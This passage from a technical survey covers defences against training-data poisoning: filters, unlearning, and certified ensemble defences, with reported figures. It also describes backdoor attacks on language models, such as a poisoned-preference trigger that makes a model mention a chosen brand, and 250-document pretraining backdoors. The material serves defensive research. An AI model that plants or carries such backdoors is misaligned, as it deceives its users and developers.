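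They also prove that this must work when the centres of the clean and poisoned samples are at least $\sqrt{6/\varepsilon}\,\sigma$ apart, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class and $\sigma^2$ is an upper bound on each group's variance in any direction. That distance is about $11\sigma$ for 5% poison and about $35\sigma$ for 0.5%. The guarantee therefore requires a larger distance as poison becomes rarer, which favours attackers who need only a few samples.

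### Correctly labelled poison and a few known examples

Targeted clean-label poison is hard to filter out because both its labels and its pixels look normal. Testing the model on held-out data won't reveal the attack either, unless the data happen to include the target.

General-purpose filters can do badly. Han and colleagues tested SPECTRE, a refinement of the spectral approach, on four backdoors that use correctly labelled images. It reduced one backdoor's success rate from 91% to 12%, but left another's at about 90%.

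Some defenders compare the training data with a trusted set of clean samples, often 100 to 1,000 images. This set must contain no poisoned samples. Han and colleagues cite a study in which one poisoned image among 100 made a detector worse than random selection.

Their own method, SAGE, uses a much smaller set that deliberately includes known poison. In the main tests on CIFAR-10, it had 22 verified images, made up of two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. Training a classifier on so few images would lead to overfitting, so the researchers first train a network on a separate collection, CIFAR-100, to place images of the same class close together. They then freeze it and give every remaining training image $i$ the score

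$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and verified image $j$, $g_j$ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the closest images dominate. The defender removes any image that scores at least 0.5. For example, if $\tau$ is 13, the defender removes an image that is equally similar to all 20 clean examples if its similarity to the two poisons is at least 0.18 higher.

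SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average from each of the three targeted attacks, at every size of pixel change tested. It removed between 769 and 995 images in total, or 1.5–2% of the training set. In one test of gradient matching, the attack succeeded 5% of the time under both SAGE and a rival method, EPIC, but EPIC discarded 20,174 images and SAGE discarded 897. On Tiny ImageNet, a set with 200 classes, SAGE found only about half of the poisons, and the attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%. SAGE was also less effective against the four backdoors, which still worked on 13–46% of triggered images.

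The gradient-matching results probably overstate what the filters achieved. Networks trained without a defence were about 95% accurate, but those trained after a neighbour-based filter removed roughly 200 of the 50,000 images were only about 90% accurate. Removing so few images can't plausibly explain a five-point drop, so the defended networks probably differed in some other way, which may also have weakened the attack.

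Finding the two known poisons could be the hardest part. If 1% of the images are poisoned, an expert who makes no mistakes has to check about 200 random images to find two. An inspector who misses 86% of poisons would need to check about 1,400. The method also relies on the known poisons resembling the unknown ones. An attacker could make the poisons more varied, though perhaps less effective, and Han and colleagues haven't tested this.

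### What false alarms cost

Every filter also removes genuine data. If a defender always discards 5% of each class and the attacker has added 3%, two-fifths of the discarded samples are genuine even if the filter finds all the poison. If there was no attack, all the discarded samples are genuine. Steinhardt and colleagues illustrate their filter with thresholds that would exclude 30% of the clean data, although their bounds assume that the defender trains on all the clean data.

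The genuine samples that a filter removes tend to be unusual for their class. In a mailbox that is mostly in English, a few legitimate emails in Portuguese may lie far from the centre of their class and have few neighbours. Removing them could make the classifier unreliable for the people who write them, which is much the same harm as an attacker causes by poisoning a subpopulation. If the group is small, overall accuracy would barely fall.

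Filtering can increase the damage from an attack. In Diakonikolas and colleagues' regression tests, most of the simpler filters did worse than no filter once there was enough poison. They mainly removed good samples, which gave the remaining poison more influence. With very little poison, however, every method improved on the original error rate for one dataset, apparently because the data already contained a few natural outliers and removing them helped.

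A trusted set helps limit false alarms if it covers all the classes. When Han and colleagues picked SAGE's clean examples at random instead of taking the same number from each class, the number of clean images SAGE removed rose from about 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200. Koh and colleagues also mention an attack they didn't try, in which the poison makes the filter discard especially useful clean samples.

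### Removing poison from a finished model

A defender may discover the poison only after training. Retraining without it can take a lot of computation, so researchers have tried machine unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to remove the influence of particular samples. One method reverses ordinary training by changing the parameters to increase the loss on the poisoned samples. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) uses at most 50 such steps on models that summarise text, and returns to an earlier version if quality on clean data falls below 95% of the original. The models lost very little quality.

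A model that fits the poison badly may still differ from one trained on clean data. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested several practical unlearning methods and concluded that they "currently provide limited benefit over retraining". *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) had found that unlearning reduced the damage from flipped labels but never fully removed it.

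Retraining isn't a complete repair either if the defender has found only some of the poison. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, the attacker altered 1% of the training data, and even when the defender had identified 80% of the altered samples, retraining without them failed. An unlearning method called Selective Synaptic Dampening removed one simple backdoor when the defender knew only 10% of the poisoned samples. It can do better than retraining because it changes the parameters that store the backdoor, while a model retrained on the remaining poison learns the backdoor again.

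Later methods build on this advantage. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) cut the average accuracy lost in such a repair from 5.68% to 1.41%. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for the original training data. The defender instead uses a small set of samples with the same kind of corruption, which was enough to nearly eliminate backdoors. For mislabelled data, the method recovered much of the lost performance, but not all. A defender who can't tell what kind of corruption to imitate couldn't assemble such a set.

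Deleting data can also set off an attack. Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023) describe an attacker who adds a few samples that together have almost no effect on the model's predictions. The attacker then asks the developer to delete some of them, as a person might under a privacy law. Once the developer complies, the remaining samples make the model misclassify the target.

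## Can a learner be guaranteed to stay reliable on poisoned data?

Some defences limit how much any small set of training samples can affect a prediction, so they can leave the poison in the data, whereas a filter has to find it. A proof of such a limit is called a certificate, and it holds against every attack within a stated poison budget, including attacks that no one has invented yet.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

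Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a simple way to get certificates for neural networks. The defender

1. computes a number from each training sample, such as the sum of an image's pixel values;
2. divides that number by $k$ and uses the remainder to assign the sample to one of $k$ parts;
3. trains a separate model on each part;
4. shows a new input to all $k$ models and returns the label with the most votes.

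The number in the first step, called a hash, must depend only on the sample itself. If the defender instead assigned samples to the parts in turn, one inserted sample would shift all the later ones into different parts and could change every model. With a hash, an inserted sample changes only one part and therefore only one model. Training also has to be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the samples in each part and fix the random seed.

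A changed vote does most harm if it moves from the leading label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the leading label $c$. The prediction stays the same as long as the number of inserted or removed samples is at most

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\,(n_{c'} + t_{c'})}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $t_{c'}$ is 1 if the label $c'$ would win a tie against $c$ and 0 if it would lose. The brackets mean rounding down.

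Suppose 50 models, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote on a photograph, with 36 votes for "cat", 10 for "dog" and 4 for other labels. Inserting or removing one training sample can change only one model's vote, and 13 switches from "cat" to "dog" would tie the vote at 23 each. The prediction therefore tolerates 13 inserted or removed samples if ties go to "cat", and 12 otherwise. It tolerates only six altered samples, because the new version of a sample may land in a different part, so each alteration counts as one removal and one insertion.

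The defender can calculate a guarantee from models already trained on poisoned data. If the clean dataset is within 13 insertions or removals of the defender's, models trained on the clean dataset would have given the same answer.

### What the vote costs in accuracy

An ensemble of $k$ models can't tolerate more than $k/2$ changes, even if the vote is unanimous. A large guarantee therefore requires many parts, and each model sees little data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The last column gives the largest number of insertions or removals at which at least half of the test images were both correctly classified and certified:

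| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

A ResNet-18 trained on all of CIFAR-10 is about 95% accurate, so even the best of these ensembles is much less accurate. The guarantees also cover far fewer changes than known attacks make. Gradient matching altered 500 CIFAR-10 images, which counts as 1,000 changes. To guarantee resistance to that many, even a unanimous ensemble would need 2,000 parts of 25 images each. A smaller ensemble might resist the attack in practice, but the certificate wouldn't prove it.

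If a model needs $n$ samples to learn the task, a defender with $N$ samples can make only about $N/n$ useful parts, which is the same scaling as in the lethal dose conjecture. Partitioning therefore works badly where labels are scarce. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, tried it on Cora-ML, a graph whose nodes fall into seven classes. With only 80 parts, accuracy dropped from 79% to about 40%. With 281 parts, each model had about four labelled nodes, fewer than the number of classes. They remedy this by letting each model label more nodes and train on its most confident guesses. This doesn't weaken the certificate, because the guesses depend only on the labels in that model's own part.

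The loss of accuracy is much smaller if the attacker can change only labels. The images are then trustworthy, so all the models can share features learned from the whole unlabelled dataset, and the defender only has to split the labels. Sharing features raised the accuracy of Levine and Feizi's CIFAR-10 ensemble with 1,000 parts from 44.5% to 89.0%. Half of the test images were correctly classified and certified against 392 label flips.

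### Tighter certificates

The basic certificate assumes that every poisoned sample changes the vote of a model that supported the leading label. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) relax this assumption in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* by letting the models' training sets overlap. They cut the data into $kd$ small pieces and train $kd$ models on $d$ pieces each. Each model still trains on about $1/k$ of the data, but each sample now reaches a fixed group of $d$ models. Some of those may already vote for the runner-up, and the attacker gains nothing by poisoning them.

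If a share $a$ of the group votes for the leader and a share $b$ for the runner-up, one sample can narrow the gap by at most

$$\frac{1 + a - b}{k}$$

as a share of all the votes. The original method has to assume $2/k$. With $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.2$, the new figure is $1.5/k$, a quarter less. The certificate still assumes that the attacker chooses the groups where a sample does most harm.

The table shows the share of test images that were correctly classified and certified, using 50 parts for CIFAR-10 and 1,200 for MNIST. The overlapping version has $d = 32$:

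| Dataset | Images inserted or removed | Separate parts | Overlapping parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 63.2% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 46.4% | 50.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 19.4% | 19.9% |
| MNIST | 100 | 92.1% | 93.0% |
| MNIST | 300 | 77.1% | 80.2% |
| MNIST | 400 | 61.8% | 64.3% |

Ten images are 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and 400 images are 0.67% of the MNIST training set. The improvement is at most four points, and it requires 32 times as many models, which comes to 1,600 for CIFAR-10 and 38,400 for MNIST.

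Both methods also assume that a single poisoned sample is enough to change a model's vote, which is often far too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many label flips it would take to change each model's vote. Its method, EnsembleCert, then finds the combination of models that the attacker could change with the fewest flips. Suppose ten models vote 7 to 3 and ties go to the leader. The attacker has to change three votes, so the old certificate tolerates two flips. If changing each vote takes 30 flips, the attacker needs 90, and the prediction tolerates 89.

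To count the flips, Mohgaonkar and colleagues use the fact that an infinitely wide neural network behaves like a kernel method, which compares a new input with every training sample. In the simplest case, with two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$ and strong regularisation, the prediction is the sign of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, Q(x_t, x_i)$$

where $Q$ measures how similar the network considers the input $x_t$ and the training sample $x_i$. The attacker's best plan is to flip the label that contributes most to the current answer, then the next, until the sign changes. Counting these flips gives the exact minimum.

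On CIFAR-10, the median certified robustness was 219 label flips with the training data split into ten parts, and 173 with 1,000 parts. On MNIST, it was 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. Splitting the data very finely can therefore waste the robustness of the individual models. But these medians cover only correctly classified images, and Levine and Feizi's 1,000-part ensemble, which used a different type of model, reached 392 on a stricter measure. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also trained a single model on all the CIFAR-10 labels and could certify some of its predictions against 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. The certificate is exact only in the limit of infinite width, because the output of a real, finite network only approximates that of the kernel method.

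### Bounding every training step

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, certify a single model rather than an ensemble. They replace each parameter with an interval that contains every value it could have after any permitted attack. The intervals start with zero width because the attacker can't influence the initial parameters. At each training step, the method calculates the range of possible gradients and widens the intervals to match.

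An arbitrary poisoned sample could have an enormous gradient, so the learner clips every entry of every gradient to between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$. If the attacker can replace $n$ of the $b$ samples in a batch, the largest possible average gradient for one parameter is

$$\frac{1}{b}\Big(\text{sum of the } b-n \text{ largest clean gradients} \; + \; n\kappa\Big)$$

where each clean gradient takes its own highest possible value. For example, let $b = 100$, $n = 1$ and $\kappa = 1$, and suppose every clean sample has a gradient of 0.2 for this parameter. The average can be anywhere from 0.188 to 0.208. With a step size of 0.1, the parameter's interval is 0.002 wide after the first step. In the second step, the clean gradients are themselves uncertain because they depend on the parameters, so the interval widens further. If every combination of values in the final intervals gives an input the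 same label, no permitted attack can change that label.

This typically less than doubles the training time. The guarantee applies only if the attacker can't affect the order of the samples, the initial parameters or settings such as the step size. The intervals can become too wide to be useful, partly because they are calculated from the worst replacement for each parameter separately, although a real attacker has to use the same samples for all of them. The calculation also allows for every batch being poisoned afresh. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often required large batches or few passes through the data, and were weaker for classifiers with many classes. Mohgaonkar and colleagues, who tested the approach as a rival to their own, say that the bounds can become meaningless within a few steps. An exact version avoids the loose intervals, but it requires a copy of all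 the parameters for every training step and can take impractically long to solve.

### An unchanged prediction can be wrong

All of these certificates guarantee that poison hasn't changed a prediction, but the prediction can still be wrong. Balcan and colleagues give the example of a classifier that ignores its training data and labels everything negative. No attack can change its answers, so all its predictions would be certified against any amount of poison. The 50-part CIFAR-10 ensemble misclassifies 30% of test images even without an attack, and many of those mistakes may be certified. Researchers can exclude them when they report certified accuracy because they know the test labels, but a user with a new input has no label to check against.

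Balcan and colleagues designed learners that return, for each input, a label and the largest share $\eta$ of corrupted training data under which that label is provably correct, provided the true rule belongs to the learner's family of classifiers. To find $\eta$, the learner looks for the classifier with the fewest training errors among those that label the input 0, and does the same for label 1.

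Suppose a spam filter has 1,000 training emails. The best classifier that marks a new email as spam makes 4 training errors, while the best one that marks it as legitimate makes 60. The true rule would make no errors on clean data, so if the attacker corrupted at most 59 emails, it makes at most 59 errors on the poisoned data and must mark the new email as spam. The filter therefore answers "spam" with $\eta$ = 5.9%.

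No learner with this guarantee can be confident on more inputs. Suppose two rules disagree on an input and on a fraction $2\eta$ of the training data. If the attacker relabels half of the samples on which they disagree, the learner can't tell which rule is true. Kearns and Li use a similar argument to prove their limit.

In one example, the classifiers are linear, the inputs are spread evenly over a ball in nine dimensions, and 1% of the data is poisoned. With enough data, the learner is confident on over 80% of inputs. The proven share is roughly $1 - \pi\sqrt{d}\,(2\eta + 0.001)$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\eta$ is the poisoned fraction. With the same 1% poisoned, it falls to about 34% for 100 features, and for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit the formula is negative and so gives no guarantee.

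The guarantee also assumes that the true rule belongs to the family, but real emails may not follow any rule in it, and genuine labels contain mistakes. Balcan and colleagues have a version for such data with a weaker guarantee, that whenever the learner makes a confident mistake, every classifier in the family with a low error rate makes the same one. With large neural networks, some network would fit the training data perfectly whichever label it gave the new email, so the learner would always abstain. Blum and Saless developed their regularised version for this situation, and it takes the complexity of the competing classifiers into account.

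### One prediction or the average

Against a targeted attack, a user needs a certificate for the single input, because it holds even if the attacker spends the entire budget on that input. Against an indiscriminate attack, the user needs a limit on the average error, but such a limit doesn't protect any particular input. Even under Steinhardt and colleagues' 7% limit for two digits, a targeted input could be among the 7% misclassified.

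Certificates for single inputs imply a lower limit on average accuracy. If 50.3% of test images are correctly classified and certified against ten changes, no attack with ten changes can lower accuracy on the test set below 50.3%. This limit is pessimistic because it allows the attacker a different poisoned dataset for each image, when a real attacker must use the same one for all of them. Wang and colleagues describe a test set of two inputs where the attacker can change either prediction but not both. Neither input has a certificate, yet accuracy can't fall below 50%. The gap was small in their experiments with a budget of one change. For the original method with 50 parts, 67.9% of CIFAR-10 images had individual certificates, and the guaranteed accuracy was 68.8%. Calculating the guaranteed accuracy for larger budgets takes far more computation.

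### Certificates for generated text

Each token a language model generates depends on the ones before it, so a certificate for the tenth token gives no guarantee if the attacker can change the third. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, deal with this by having an ensemble vote on each token and continue from the winner. The certificate for a passage is then the smallest certificate of any of its tokens.

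They also distinguish stability, which means that the attacker can't change the text at all, from validity, which means that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful text. Validity usually takes more poison to break. Suppose 20 models cast 12 votes for one token, 6 for another and 2 for a third. The attacker can put the second token ahead by changing four votes. Putting a token with no votes ahead takes seven changes, because six produce at best a three-way tie at 6.

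Ghitu and Wicker split a set of human preferences between answers into 20 parts and fine-tuned a copy of the same pretrained model on each. These are the results for OLMo-1B, which has about a billion parameters:

| Changes to the preference data | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts where the first token can't change | 94.6% | 83.2% | 70.2% | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Prompts where it can't become the harmful token | 100% | 100% | 99.1% | 82.6% | 54.8% |
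| Average stable length, in tokens | 6.1 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Average length protected from the harmful text, in tokens | 20.8 | 19.7 | 19.3 | 14.7 | 9.2 |

The stable passages are very short. The validity figures are better, but they cover only one specific harmful answer, so the model could still give the same advice in different words. Another version of the certificate protected the first token on 99% of prompts even at nine changes. But it assumes the attacker shares one budget across a batch of prompts, so the guarantee holds on average over the batch and doesn't protect a chosen prompt.

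Guarantees were stronger for a task with short, fixed answers. Ghitu and Wicker trained an ensemble of 500 models, each on 100 examples, to choose which of 150 software tools an AI agent should call. For the median request, an attacker would have to make 249 changes to the training data to switch the call to a different valid one, and the maximum possible for this ensemble is 250. That is about 0.5% of the 50,000 examples if the attacker inserts or removes examples, or about 0.25% if the attacker rewrites them, because each rewrite counts as two changes. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning.

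They also attacked the 20-model ensembles with far more poison than any of these certificates covers. They altered about 10% of the preference data so that a model would mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or Starbucks, whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?" The attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model and at most 5.7% against an ensemble. The ensemble did better in all 24 comparisons, which covered three models, four subjects and two sampling settings.

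This is good experimental evidence that the ensemble helps, but not a guarantee. If the poison is spread evenly, all 20 models train on it, so there are no clean models to outvote the poisoned ones. One likely explanation for the improvement is that voting suppresses outputs that most of the models don't produce, so a subject that each model mentions a third of the time rarely wins. Another is that each model in the ensemble trained for 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, and may have learned the backdoor less well. Comparing the ensemble with a single model trained for 250 steps would help separate these explanations.

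### The cost at the scale of current language models

Training an ensemble needn't take much more computation than training one model, because each member sees only its own share of the data. Running the ensemble does take much more. The 500 tool-choosing models took 150 seconds to answer a request on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require hundreds of processors. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the ensemble about six times faster, but lowered its accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 changes.

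For pretraining, the shortage of data per model is a bigger obstacle. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor. To certify a prediction against that many, a defender would have to split the training data into at least 500 parts, even if the models trained on them all agreed. Each part of the 260 billion tokens used for Souly and colleagues' largest model would hold 520 million tokens. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the original. Abstract Gradient Training avoids splitting the data, but its intervals widen with every training step, and according to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, researchers have tested it only on small networks.

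Fine-tuning is more practical because the models in an ensemble can all start from the same large pretrained model, but the certificate then covers only the fine-tuning data. A backdoor from pretraining would be present in every model in the ensemble, so they could all vote for the attacker's answer.
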